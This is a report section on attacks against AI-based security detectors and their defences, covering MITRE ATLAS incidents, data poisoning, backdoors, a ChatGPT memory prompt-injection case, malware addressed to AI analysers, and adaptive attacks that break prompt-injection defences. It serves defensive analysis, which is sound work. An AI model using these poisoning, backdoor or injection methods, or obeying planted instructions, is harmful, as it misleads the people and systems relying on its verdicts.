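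The form alone also does not determine how many people an attack affects. *Attacks, Defenses, and Tools* (Fazelnia, Khokhlov and Mirakhorli, 2022) distinguishes targeted attacks, which affect only a chosen set of inputs, from indiscriminate ones. The poison that moved the threshold was indiscriminate, but a backdoor planted through the same collection of files would have been targeted.

### Backdoors, planted documents and cloned voices

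A backdoor is hard to classify because adding its trigger to the threat looks like camouflage. MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion* treats planting the backdoor and using the trigger as a single technique against security monitoring.

One way to classify such a case is to run the file through a clean copy of the detector. Suppose an attacker alters the detector so that it subtracts 10 points from any file containing a certain string. A threat containing that string scores −3 on the altered detector but 7 on the clean copy, so this is algorithmic poisoning. Camouflage would have lowered both scores. If the string also counts as a unit of benign text, the scores are −4 and 6, so camouflage lowered the score by 1 point and the alteration lowered it by 10.

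MITRE's entry also includes biased sampling, in which an attacker makes rare but important signs of an attack scarcer in the training data. This counts as data poisoning even if every remaining example is genuine and correctly labelled, because the data as a whole misleads the model.

A planted web page can be false information when a language model retrieves it and become data poisoning if the developer later trains on it. Both can happen in the typical AI system that Kiribuchi and colleagues describe, which looks up outside knowledge while in use and whose developers regularly fine-tune it on data from its operation. Removing the page stops the model from retrieving it but does not undo the training. The wrong answers the page caused might also enter the training data, even if the page never does.

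Security companies often define data poisoning more broadly. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* applies the term to corrupted retrieval data as well as training data. This is convenient for someone who has to protect all the documents, but it makes it easy to miss that the two kinds of damage are repaired differently.

Some AI assistants keep a memory of earlier conversations, and an attack on that memory falls between false information and poisoning. The security blog Embrace the Red showed that instructions hidden in a shared Google document could make ChatGPT store false facts in its memory and use them in later sessions. The effect lasted, as it does with poisoning, but the model's parameters didn't change. The attack therefore counts as stored false information, and deleting the memory would have removed it.

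The form of deception a cloned voice represents depends on how it is used. It is camouflage if an impostor uses it to pass voice verification, and false information if someone uses it to say, on a call that a system transcribes, that a customer has approved a payment. If the verifier updates its stored sample after every accepted call, each successful use of the clone also corrupts the data for the next comparison, which is a form of data poisoning.

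Other classification schemes have similar overlaps. MITRE ATT&CK separates stealth from impairment by the attacker's intent, and some techniques appear in both categories, as Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains. Sorting attacks by what the attacker altered has a practical advantage, because an investigator who finds that a log has stopped can usually work out what changed but may never learn the attacker's intent.

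Attackers can also combine forms. Suppose the invented scanner's staff review the highest scores first. An attacker adds 2 units of benign text to the threat, which lowers its score to 5. A score of 5 still raises an alarm. But if the attacker also submits 1,000 harmless files that score 7, the staff will spend all 50 reviews on those and never reach the threat.

### Seventeen incidents in MITRE's catalogue

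The non-profit organisation MITRE publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The July 2026 edition has case studies numbered up to 67, each labelled an incident or an exercise (MITRE, 2026). Most of the exercises are demonstrations by researchers or security companies. Case studies 1 to 56 consist of 39 exercises and 17 incidents.

Six of these 17 incidents fit the definition of deception used here, and three of those six concern identity checks. The others did not involve deceiving a security system. In one, criminals used stolen credentials to run language models at other people's expense. In another, a malicious software package copied its users' emails to an attacker.

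Two people in China deceived the face recognition service of Shanghai's tax office. They bought high-definition photographs of other people's faces on a black market and used software to turn them into videos with blinking eyes. A virtual camera app on cheap, modified phones passed the videos to the service as if they came from a real camera. The pair sent invoices from a fake company and collected $77 million in a scheme that began in 2018.

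This case could be classed as either camouflage or false information. It fits camouflage if the threat is the fraudulent login, because the video disguised it. But nobody was in front of a camera, so the observation was fabricated.

The second identity case is easier to classify. A man in the United States received at least $3.4 million after filing at least 180 false unemployment claims in California, using stolen identities, from October 2020 to December 2021. He obtained fake driving licences with photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig for the selfie that the verification company ID.me compared with each licence. The same man was in both pictures, so accepting them would not have been a face-matching error. The case counts as false information because the licences were fake.

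The third is ProKYC, a tool that its makers sell to criminals for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and other financial services. It produces fake identity documents and matching deepfake videos. MITRE labels the case an incident, but describes how a buyer could use the tool rather than a particular fraud.

One of the remaining three is a clear case of camouflage. Attackers made phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, and altered the logos by hand. A commercial detector examined the pages with several image classifiers, each checking for a different sign of phishing. The altered logos got past the classifier that compares a page with a brand's usual appearance, but other parts of the system flagged the pages.

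The fifth incident is the malware from 2025 that contained a message for AI analysers, an unsuccessful attempt at false information.

The sixth may be data poisoning. In 2020, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed a sudden rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a program that rewrites code to produce many variants of one file and uploaded them to VirusTotal within a short time. Their code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same compilation time. Most would not run, but several antivirus companies began to classify them as that ransomware. MITRE concludes that the variants poisoned the data from which models learn to recognise the family. It gives no measurement of whether any detector became worse, and the uploader and their purpose remain unknown.

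None of the six incidents involved an attacker altering a detector's parameters, and none was a clear case of hiding. The other 11 incidents include the malicious models on Hugging Face, but the scanner that missed them was not a learned detector.

MITRE also rates the evidence for each technique. Under its September 2025 definitions, a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Evading a model and placing malware in a model file are both rated realized. PromptRiskDB, a site that reproduces ATLAS entries, lists poisoning training data as realized too. Poisoning a model, which includes changing its parameters directly, is only demonstrated. A "realized" rating means only that an attacker has used the technique in a real incident, so it does not show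 how often the technique is used or whether the attack succeeded.

The catalogue's growth does not measure how often attacks occur either. The number of case studies roughly doubled in ten months, from 33 in September 2025. But Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE has made cases easier to submit and has expanded its coverage of language models and AI agents. Some new entries also describe old events. The phishing pages with altered logos, for example, date from December 2022 but entered the catalogue nearly three years later.

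ATLAS also has gaps. When Kiribuchi and colleagues compared it with their own list in 2025, they found no entry for Rowhammer attacks.

#### What the exercises show about access

The exercises show how much access an attacker needs, though not how often criminals attack. In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security found that Proofpoint's email filter wrote its model's scores into message headers. They sent many emails through the filter, trained a copy of the model on the scores, and used the copy to write malicious emails that the real filter let through. They did not need the model's parameters, which PythiaCyber assumed attackers would know.

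Another exercise suggests that the access needed for algorithmic poisoning is sometimes easier to get than expected. In 2023, researchers at Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private stores of packaged software exposed on the internet through configuration mistakes. About 70% also let outsiders write to them. The open stores contained more than 1,000 different AI models that anyone could download without logging in. An attacker might have replaced some of the models with altered versions, though MITRE did not say in its account how many were security models.

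### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The phishing case comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2023 position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and companies. They note that practitioners remain sceptical of adversarial machine learning despite thousands of papers on weaknesses in models. Their evidence includes three real-world case studies and a review of recent papers from leading conferences. They also published screenshots of 100 phishing pages that they describe as evasive.

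*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports finding no attacker who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack. If that is still true, criminals hardly use the most studied method of camouflage.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument for network intrusion detectors. Outsiders don't have the model's gradients, these systems are not built for outsiders to query, and the features of network traffic are so closely related that an attacker can rarely change just one. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model. However, it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues to show that real cases are lacking, so it is not independent evidence. The conclusion also favours the paper's own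 proposal, which avoids the burden of defending against gradient-based attacks.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker can still search systematically by trial and error. The finished file may not show how the attacker found the changes, so investigators could catch the malware without realizing that a gradient attack produced it.

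Criminals may also not need more advanced methods. *SpacePhish* (2022) argues that real attackers try to evade a detector only if the benefits justify the effort and expense. Someone who can edit a logo in a few minutes has little reason to train a proxy model unless the edited logo stops working.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar view from a 2022 workshop of specialists. The participants thought that most attacks had taken place in research settings. They expected attacks to become more common, and suspected this would happen mainly where defeating a model brings a clear financial or strategic benefit. The identity frauds in ATLAS fit that expectation, although the two with known losses both began before the workshop.

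### Attacks that nobody reports

Nobody has a reliable count of these attacks. Vectra AI checked analyst reports and surveys for figures on how often data poisoning occurs and found none. The company sells security products, so it would have had good reason to quote a high figure.

The threat reports from 2025 and 2026 discussed in earlier sections do not show what proportion of attacks involved deceiving a learned detector.

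Publicly known cases are only part of the total. If attackers make *N* attempts, the expected number of public cases is

*N* × *d* × *r*,

where *d* is the chance that someone detects an attempt and *r* is the chance that a detected attempt becomes public. Both can differ greatly between forms. Suppose that victims make a tenth of detected attempts public and that they detect half of all camouflage but only 2% of backdoors. Out of 100 attempts of each kind, about five cases of camouflage would become public on average. For backdoors the average would be 0.2, and there would be an 82% chance that not one became public. These detection rates are invented, but they show why the absence of known cases is much weaker evidence for backdoors than for camouflage.

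The known cases may also misrepresent how well attacks work. The altered logos were discovered in the logs of a system that still flagged the pages, and the message to AI analysers failed in Check Point's tests. If either attack had worked perfectly, researchers might not have noticed it. Fraud is easier to discover because money is missing, which may partly explain why identity checks are so prominent among the incidents.

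Companies have reasons not to publicise attacks, since a published case may embarrass them or help other attackers. In September 2024, MITRE (2024) launched a scheme through which trusted contributors share anonymised data on AI incidents. These contributors may therefore know of cases that never appear in the public catalogue.

### Is deception expensive and rare?

In the cases where attackers are known to have made money, deception was inexpensive and did not require talented programmers. This contradicts part of PythiaCyber's reassurance to readers in July 2025 that deception was expensive, required talented programmers and was not yet mainstream. The man who deceived ID.me needed stolen identities, fake licences and wigs. If the 180 known claims were all that he filed, he received about $19,000 per claim. He was sentenced to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud,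 but criminals operating from abroad may avoid such punishment.

Developing a deception and using it have different costs. If the development costs *F* and each use costs *c*, then *n* uses cost

*F*/*n* + *c*

each. The Belfer Center's report imagines a terrorist who makes self-driving cars misread stop signs with $1.50 worth of tape. That price covers *c* but leaves out the work of finding a pattern that fools the cars. PythiaCyber's talented programmers belong to *F*, and their cost matters less once many people use what they have made. If a tool costs $200,000 to develop and 1,000 criminals buy it, each has to pay only $200 to cover the development. ProKYC shows that such a market exists for identity fraud, and the Cylance bypass was similarly easy to reuse.

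Some forms of deception are more common than others. Hiding is clearly common, since ransomware groups regularly disable endpoint security software, but they would do the same to products without AI. False information is also routine in war, though it is often unclear whether it deceives software or people.

Camouflage against learned detectors does occur, but the known criminal cases involve edited logos and animated photographs, not the optimised patterns that PythiaCyber's description fits better. The part of ATLAS considered here contains one suspected case of data poisoning against a security system and none of algorithmic poisoning. PythiaCyber may well be right that these two forms are uncommon, but they are also the ones a victim is least likely to notice.

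## Which defences work against camouflage, hiding and false information?

Camouflage, hiding and false information all take place while a system is in use, but a better detector helps mainly against camouflage. Most defences against hiding and false information change the system around the detector.

### Adversarial training

One way to make a detector resist disguises is to train it on them. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the examples as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average error on the worst disguise of each example:

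minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*; θ), *y*) over all *d* with ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε ],

where ε is the largest change the developer prepares for. Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019), in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, call the two parts the min step and the max step. In the max step, the developer plays the attacker and searches for the change *d* that raises the error most. In the min step, the developer adjusts θ to reduce the error on the altered example, which keeps its correct label. Training alternates between the two.

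In a detector that computes a weighted sum, for example, an attacker who can shift every feature by up to ε can lower the sum by up to ε times the total size of the weights, ignoring their signs. In the earlier example of a picture with 100,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, that total is 100, so shifts of 0.01 lower the sum by 1. If the detector relied on a single feature with a weight of 10, the same shift would lower the sum by only 0.1. Adversarial training therefore favours a few strong clues over many faint ones. The faint clues may be genuine, which helps to explain why, according to NIST, the method usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

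Adversarial training also takes more computation. If finding each disguise takes ten gradient steps, the developer computes about eleven gradients per example instead of one. A developer could instead train on disguises computed against a similar network, but *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that this does not stop an attacker with white-box access.

The main weakness of adversarial training is that developers must choose in advance which changes to train against. Zhang and colleagues, who made the adversarial clothes, tested a detector that other researchers had trained against changes of at most 4 levels out of 255 in each pixel value. Clothes can change pixel values by far more than that. In digital tests, the detector's average precision for people was 93.72% when they wore a random pattern and 5.97% when they wore the adversarial one. An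 undefended detector's precision fell to 0.03% with the adversarial pattern, so the training made little difference.

Adversarial training works better when it uses changes suited to the attack. *PBCAT* (2025) extends it to physical attacks on object detectors, and *ARMOR* (2026) reports a test with a printed patch on the roof of a real car. The patch reduced an undefended detector's confidence score for the car to 0.01. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 0.38, and ARMOR's training method raised it to 0.75. However, the attacker had the training data and the original model; an attacker who designed the patch against the defended model would be harder to defend against. In a further test with palm-sized toy cars and motion blur, the ARMOR-trained model resisted the attacks but did worse than the other models on cars without patches.

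### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

A detector that withstands every attack in testing may still fail against a better one. Randomised smoothing offers a proof instead. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change shorter than *R* can alter this answer, where

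*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)).

Here σ is the noise level, and *p*_A and *p*_B are the probabilities that a noisy copy falls into the most likely and the second most likely class. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components.

If σ is 0.5, *p*_A is 0.9 and *p*_B is 0.1, then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The guarantee holds because changing the input by *d* moves the cloud of noisy copies by *d*. If *d* is short compared with the noise, the new cloud largely overlaps the old one and the majority can't change.

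The system has to estimate these probabilities by sampling, which limits what it can prove. Even if it gave the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies of a picture, it could claim with 99.9% confidence only that *p*_A was above about 0.99993. At this noise level, that makes *R* at most about 1.9. Adding more noise increases σ, but it also makes the copies harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues measured this cost on ImageNet, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1:

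| Certified radius | Correct, with a proof up to that radius | Correct on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 covers a change of 8 levels out of 255 in each of 1,000 pixels, but a new coat of paint changes a picture far more. If a truck fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 colour values, and white stripes change half of these by 150 levels, the length of that change is √15,000 × 150/255, or about 72. This is 24 times the largest radius in the table. If the truck filled only 20 by 20 pixels, the length would still be about 14.

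This kind of distance means little for programs. An attacker could move the features a long way without changing what the program does, by adding megabytes of harmless content or replacing a suspicious instruction with an equivalent one. Conversely, changing a single byte could turn a harmless program into a dangerous one. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions of smoothing to regions of other shapes, but a developer would still need a region that covers everything an attacker can do to a program. The guarantee is also only that the answer will not change, so if the system already misses a threat, the proof applies to that wrong answer.

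NIST names adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the three classes of defence that have proved resilient. Formal verification uses logical methods to prove that a network's output stays the same over a set of inputs. It provides strong assurance for small networks but requires too much computation for large ones.

### Finding and removing patches

Developers can also defend against patches by removing them from the picture before the detector scores it. Some programs look for areas with unusually sharp changes between pixels and smooth them, while others use a second model trained to recognise patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 94,000 images with 94 kinds of patch. The table shows five of these defences, with each one's average precision for people, averaged over 11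 detectors, and its worst result.

| Defence | How it finds patches | Average | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.74% | – |
| NutNet | Compares the image with what a generative model learned from clean images | 76.53% | 55.79% |
| PAD | Separates the patch from the rest of the image | 76.12% | 40.99% |
| NAPGuard | Uses a trained patch detector | 75.94% | 46.93% |
| LGS | Looks for sharp changes between pixels | 71.58% | 29.55% |
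| Zmask | Looks for unusually strong activity inside the network | 56.71% | 6.43% |

The best defences recovered much of the lost performance. But PAD took about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for a drone. In a test with 30 printed patches, photographed at different distances and angles, PAD also tended to misidentify people as patches and remove them. NAPGuard and LGS did better in that test.

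Defences helped less against patches that resembled ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon. Those patches were also much weaker attacks, since average precision stayed above 70% without any defence.

Unfamiliar patches are harder to defend against. One defence, SAC, scored only 4.17% against a patch design called AdvCloak. After retraining on the new dataset, which did not include AdvCloak, it scored 71.29%. The same retraining raised another defence, Adyolo, from 18.29% to only 22.36%. More varied training examples can therefore help against new patches, but not reliably.

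The results above come from patches designed to fool only the detector. Zheng and colleagues also designed patches to beat the defences, and report that these patches could substantially bypass most of the defences. PAD held up well, which they attribute to the difficulty of computing useful gradients through it. This is only modestly reassuring, because NIST describes an attack that beat several earlier defences by approximating the gradients they had obscured.

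Patch size also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that a defence called FNC kept average precision above 53% against patches of the usual size, compared with 37.30% for an undefended detector. When they made the patches one and a half times as wide and designed them to beat FNC, its advantage disappeared.

Some patch defences come with proofs, but the proofs hold only for a limited number and size of patches. Against a single patch on one detector, the certified defence ObjectSeeker achieved 69.16%, while NutNet, which has no proof, achieved 87.42%. If the developer had assumed one small patch, the guarantee would not cover someone wearing a whole outfit of adversarial clothes.

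### Liveness checks

Some liveness checks look for signs of a real person, such as depth, skin texture or small involuntary movements. Others ask the user to respond to a challenge, such as turning their head or reading out a random number. If the number has six random digits, an old recording has a one in a million chance of containing it.

A generative model that can animate a face or produce speech on demand can pass a check that asks the user to move or speak. Checking for blinking is not enough either, since the pair who deceived Shanghai's tax office used videos of faces that blinked. They supplied the videos through a virtual camera, so examining the scene shown could not reveal that nobody was there. A service can make this harder by accepting pictures only from authenticated software and cameras, but criminals may be able to tamper with their own phones.

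According to NIST, the verification company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Some used masks, deepfakes, or pictures or videos of other people. Such checks can therefore catch both crude and sophisticated attempts, but the figure includes only those the company noticed, so it can't be used to work out how many got through.

A separate check can still stop a fraud after a convincing deepfake passes a face check. For example, a bank could delay a large transfer from a new device and confirm it through the customer's old one. An impostor would then need control of the old device as well as a deepfake of the customer's face.

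### Monitoring coverage and opening containers

To defend against hiding, the operator first has to find out which inputs the detector never scored. Suppose a mail server receives 50,000 attachments in a day and the scanner returns verdicts on 48,500. Coverage is 97%, and the operator has to explain why the other 1,500 have no verdict. The total has to come from the server, because the scanner can't count files it never received.

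The operator should also break coverage down by file type, place and time. Overall coverage could be 97% even if the scanner never opens one particular format, and an attacker needs only one. A harmless test file that the scanner should flag can also reveal a gap. If malware has added a computer's main drive to the scanner's list of places to skip, as Raspberry Robin does, a test file on that drive will raise no alarm.

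Opening containers counters a common way of hiding files. The system unpacks an archive, then any archive inside it, and scans every file it finds. It needs limits on unpacking, because an archive with ten copies of another archive at each of ten levels would expand into ten billion files. If it reaches a limit, it should report "not scanned" rather than "clean". The unpacking software should also read files in the same way as the program that will eventually open them. Differences in how programs read files let malicious model files past the scanners that Qin and colleagues tested.

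Encrypted attachments remain difficult to scan. A mail system can try the passwords it finds in the message, or hold the file until the recipient explains it. If 1% of the 50,000 daily attachments can't be opened and each takes two minutes to investigate, the staff need almost 17 hours a day. Delivering these files may be cheaper if the recipients' computers scan the contents as soon as the user unpacks them, but this fails if the attacker has disabled the scanner.

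### Missing records as a signal

An operator can mark missing records as missing rather than zero, and can also have monitoring software send a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, to show that it still works. Suppose each computer sends a heartbeat every minute and the network randomly loses 1% of them. The chance of losing five in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, so five minutes without a heartbeat is almost never due to random loss.

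The monitoring software may be silent only because someone has switched off the laptop. But if the office network shows that the laptop is still sending data, someone may have disabled the software. An intruder with control of the kernel could respond by forging heartbeats, the regular messages that show the software is running, which would turn a case of hiding into one of false information. Defenders can also plant a test file that the software has to find and report, because that report is harder to fake than a heartbeat.

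### Independent sensors

A threat that one sensor can't observe may still show up on another. If three sensors each miss a threat 30% of the time, independently of one another, all three will miss it only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the time. But the rule for combining them matters. Assume that each sensor also raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases:

| The system raises an alarm if | Threats missed | False alarms | Sensors a decoy has to fool |
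|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor does | 2.7% | 2.97% | 1 |
| At least two do | 21.6% | 0.03% | 2 |
| All three do | 65.7% | 0.0001% | 3 |

An operator worried about hiding will prefer to raise an alarm when any one sensor detects something, but this rule makes decoys easier to use. Requiring the sensors to agree makes decoys harder to use, but it lets an attacker prevent every alarm by blocking one sensor. One compromise is to investigate any single alarm but require agreement before firing a missile.

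Zhang and colleagues at RAND imagined a system of this kind, in which software combined detections from cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals, and people reviewed the positive ones. The researchers concluded that fusing data from different kinds of sensor, and at different resolutions, could further reduce the risk from attacks meant to conceal an object. They did not study decoys, but they warned that many false positives could overwhelm the reviewers.

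The calculation's weakest assumption is that the sensors miss targets independently. If a truck spends 20% of its time in a building that blocks all three sensors, the system will miss it at least 20% of the time, whatever each sensor's own miss rate. Two cameras of the same model running the same software are also likely to make the same mistakes. Combining sensors helps most when an attacker would have to evade each one in a different way.

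### Cross-checking and signed sources

Independent observations also help against false information. Suppose a ship broadcasts a position 50 kilometres from the one it broadcast ten minutes earlier. It would have had to travel at 300 kilometres an hour, so at least one position must be wrong. An attacker could avoid this check by shifting the reported position slowly, and the defender would then need radar or a satellite picture to detect the false position.

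Even an imperfect check can be valuable. In the earlier example, 20 armed drones and 20 decoys faced 20 interceptors, and ten armed drones got through on average. Suppose a second sensor recognises 80% of the decoys but also mistakes 5% of the armed drones for decoys. That leaves 19 armed drones and 4 decoys to shoot at. The 20 interceptors destroy 16.5 armed drones on average, so about 3.5 get through, including the one mistaken for a decoy.

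With written reports, the equivalent is to trace each claim to its origin and count origins rather than copies. A digital signature can help. The sender uses a secret key to compute a signature from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A chain of signatures can show which camera took a picture and which programs edited it.

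A signature can't show that a message is true. A camera will validly sign a photograph of a rubber tank, or of a screen showing a generated image. An honest analyst can sign a report that repeats a chatbot's mistake, and a thief can sign anything with a stolen key. Unsigned material isn't necessarily false, since many genuine documents have no signature.

Signatures also don't prevent replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. Adding the time to the signed message usually solves this, but not for satellite navigation, where an attacker can shift the position a receiver calculates by delaying a genuine signed signal.

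Provenance is more useful when it stays attached to a claim as the claim moves between systems. In the case of the Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded, an analyst used AI to put a chatbot's finding into a standard report format. If the report had shown that the finding came from a chatbot, officials might have checked it sooner.

### Rate limits and triage

A limit on submissions makes it harder to flood a system with false alarms. In the earlier example, a scanner normally raised 1,095 alarms a day and its staff could review 1,500, but an attacker added 10,000 more. If the system accepted only 100 files a day from each account, an attacker with one account could raise the total to only 1,195, and the staff could still review every alarm. An attacker with 100 accounts could still send all 10,000, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain.

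Rate limits also slow attackers who search for camouflage by trial and error. NIST says recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A limit of 100 queries a day would stretch such a search over more than a week, but it would not stop a method that needs only 40.

If a flood of alarms gets through, triage, or deciding which alarms to review first, can reduce the damage. Staff can review one file from each group of near-identical files. They can also pick some alarms at random instead of always taking the highest-scoring ones, because an attacker can manipulate the scores.

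People can also catch camouflage that leaves a detector uncertain. The commercial phishing detector that faced altered logos sent its doubtful cases to security analysts. According to NIST, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such cases. Reviewing 46 pages to find one evasive page may be worthwhile for a bank, but it would be too much work for many small companies.

### Separating untrusted text from instructions and privileges

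A developer can mark untrusted text and train the model to ignore instructions in it. A developer can also add a separate guard model, as *WARD* (2026) does for agents that browse the web. During the guard's training, one loop searches for injections that get past it, and another updates it to recognise them. This has the same limitation as adversarial training, because the guard learns only from attacks that the search can find.

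A more dependable approach is to limit what a successful injection can do. Suppose the language model that reads suspicious files has no tools, passwords or network access, and can return only "malicious", "harmless" or "unsure". Ordinary software then decides what to do, and "harmless" never cancels another detector's alarm. A message hidden in a file might still cause a wrong verdict, but it can't make the system delete records or send them to the attacker.

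The restriction also makes the system less useful. An analyst may want the model to investigate an address it found in the file, which requires a tool and a free-form request. The developer can allow such requests one at a time, with narrow permissions, and ask a person to approve anything irreversible. A person who has to approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them carefully.

### How defences fare when the attacker adapts

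A defence tested only against old attacks can look excellent but fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with that defence in mind. NIST cites Carlini and Wagner, who bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues, who circumvented 13 defences.

Defences for language models have had the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had reported attack success rates near zero. One defence, Spotlighting, marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from trusted instructions. In the paper's test, existing attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while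 an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

These figures describe what a determined attacker can achieve. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. They tested each defence separately and warn that the percentages are not comparable between defences. Known criminals have mostly used simple methods, so a defence that stops only simple methods may still prevent many attacks. But success against old prompts is not enough reason to give a language model dangerous privileges.

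When a defence can't hold indefinitely, the speed of repair matters. Zhang and colleagues at RAND compare this to the contest over radar in the Second World War. They estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and installing a software update takes hours. The time it takes to notice an attack varies much more, because it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. Frequent spot checks may therefore save more time than faster updates.

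RAND also considered keeping spare models so that an army could replace one whose parameters an enemy had stolen. Each model would need its own share of the training data, which would make all of them weaker. RAND judged that keeping spares would generally do more harm than good unless the army had unlimited data.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to find defences that work against broad categories of attack. According to budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), existing defences were brittle because developers had focused on individual attacks and tested their work poorly.

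GARD's clearest results are resources for better testing, which DARPA began to release publicly in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). DARPA's *GARD* page lists Armory, a platform for repeatable evaluations, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a collection of attacks and defences. It also lists a Google collection of sample defences for researchers to practise on, and APRICOT, a set of 1,011 photographs of physical patches. Zheng and colleagues' dataset is more than 90 times as large as APRICOT.

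Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said in March 2024 that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences against noise patterns and physical attacks, and that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of the tools. Neither his remarks in DefenseScoop nor DARPA's programme page covers how often the defences worked. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024, when the programme was due to wind down, and nothing for 2025.

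A later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), concentrates on attack through a 24-month effort to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to expose weaknesses. DARPA acknowledges in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that most demonstrations of attacks on AI have taken place in laboratories and may not reflect military operations. The red team will test autonomous ground and air vehicles in battlefield settings.

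DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the programme to discriminative AI, meaning models that classify inputs rather than generate text or pictures. The red team may also attack the surrounding software if that degrades the model's output. In February 2026, DARPA announced a $3.9 million SABER contract with BAE Systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The company will develop physical, cyber and electronic-warfare attacks to test vehicles that the military could deploy within one to three years.

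## Which defences work against poisoned data and altered models?

A model with a good backdoor passes ordinary accuracy tests, so defenders have to keep tampered data and code out, limit the damage from whatever gets in, or search the finished model for signs of tampering. Acting early takes less work, since deleting a poisoned file before training is quick, while undoing its effect afterwards may mean retraining the model.

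### Before training: where the data came from

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (22 May 2025) announced guidance that the US cybersecurity agency issued jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and foreign partners. The guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), starts with provenance, the record of where data came from and who has changed it. The agencies recommend keeping this record in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. If the ledger fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the data.

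They also recommend cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal when an image at a lapsed web address has been replaced. Hashes don't protect against a file that was already poisoned when the dataset's maintainer computed its hash.

Developers have no original version to check web-crawled pages against, so the agencies suggest relying on consensus, such as accepting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. The Pravda network has about 150 sites and could pass this test, so a developer would have to count independent owners rather than sites. The agencies advise organisations that can't vet web-crawled data not to use it for now. They concede that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering data on that scale.

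The advice to prefer authoritative sources is hard for a security company to follow, because its scanner has to be trained on malware, which criminals write.

Comparing each file's label with those of similar files catches some poisoned data. If nine of the ten files most similar to a "harmless" file are labelled malicious, an analyst should look at it. But an attacker can evade this check by submitting hundreds of near-identical files with the same false label, so that the files most similar to each one share its label. Removing near-duplicates before the check makes this harder.

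### Why correctly labelled poison passes the filters

Clean-label poison passes every label check because its labels are correct. Many developers also remove outliers, examples that lie far from the rest, but a small trigger barely changes a file's distance from the other examples. The trigger that Severi and colleagues used against malware detectors changed 8 of 2,351 features. If a filter scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and added up the squared distances from the averages, the total for independent, normally distributed features would average 2,351, with a standard deviation of about 69. Moving 8 features to two standard deviations from their averages would add only 24 to the total on average.

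A developer could search for the combination of values that the poisoned files share. But harmless programs built with the same tools also share combinations of values, and an attacker can choose one that is already common.

The 2025 guidance suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data, provided there are only a few poisoned examples. This makes sense for scattered false labels, because clean examples contradict them. It looks unreliable against a backdoor with a rare trigger, since in later experiments about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one, however much clean text surrounded them.

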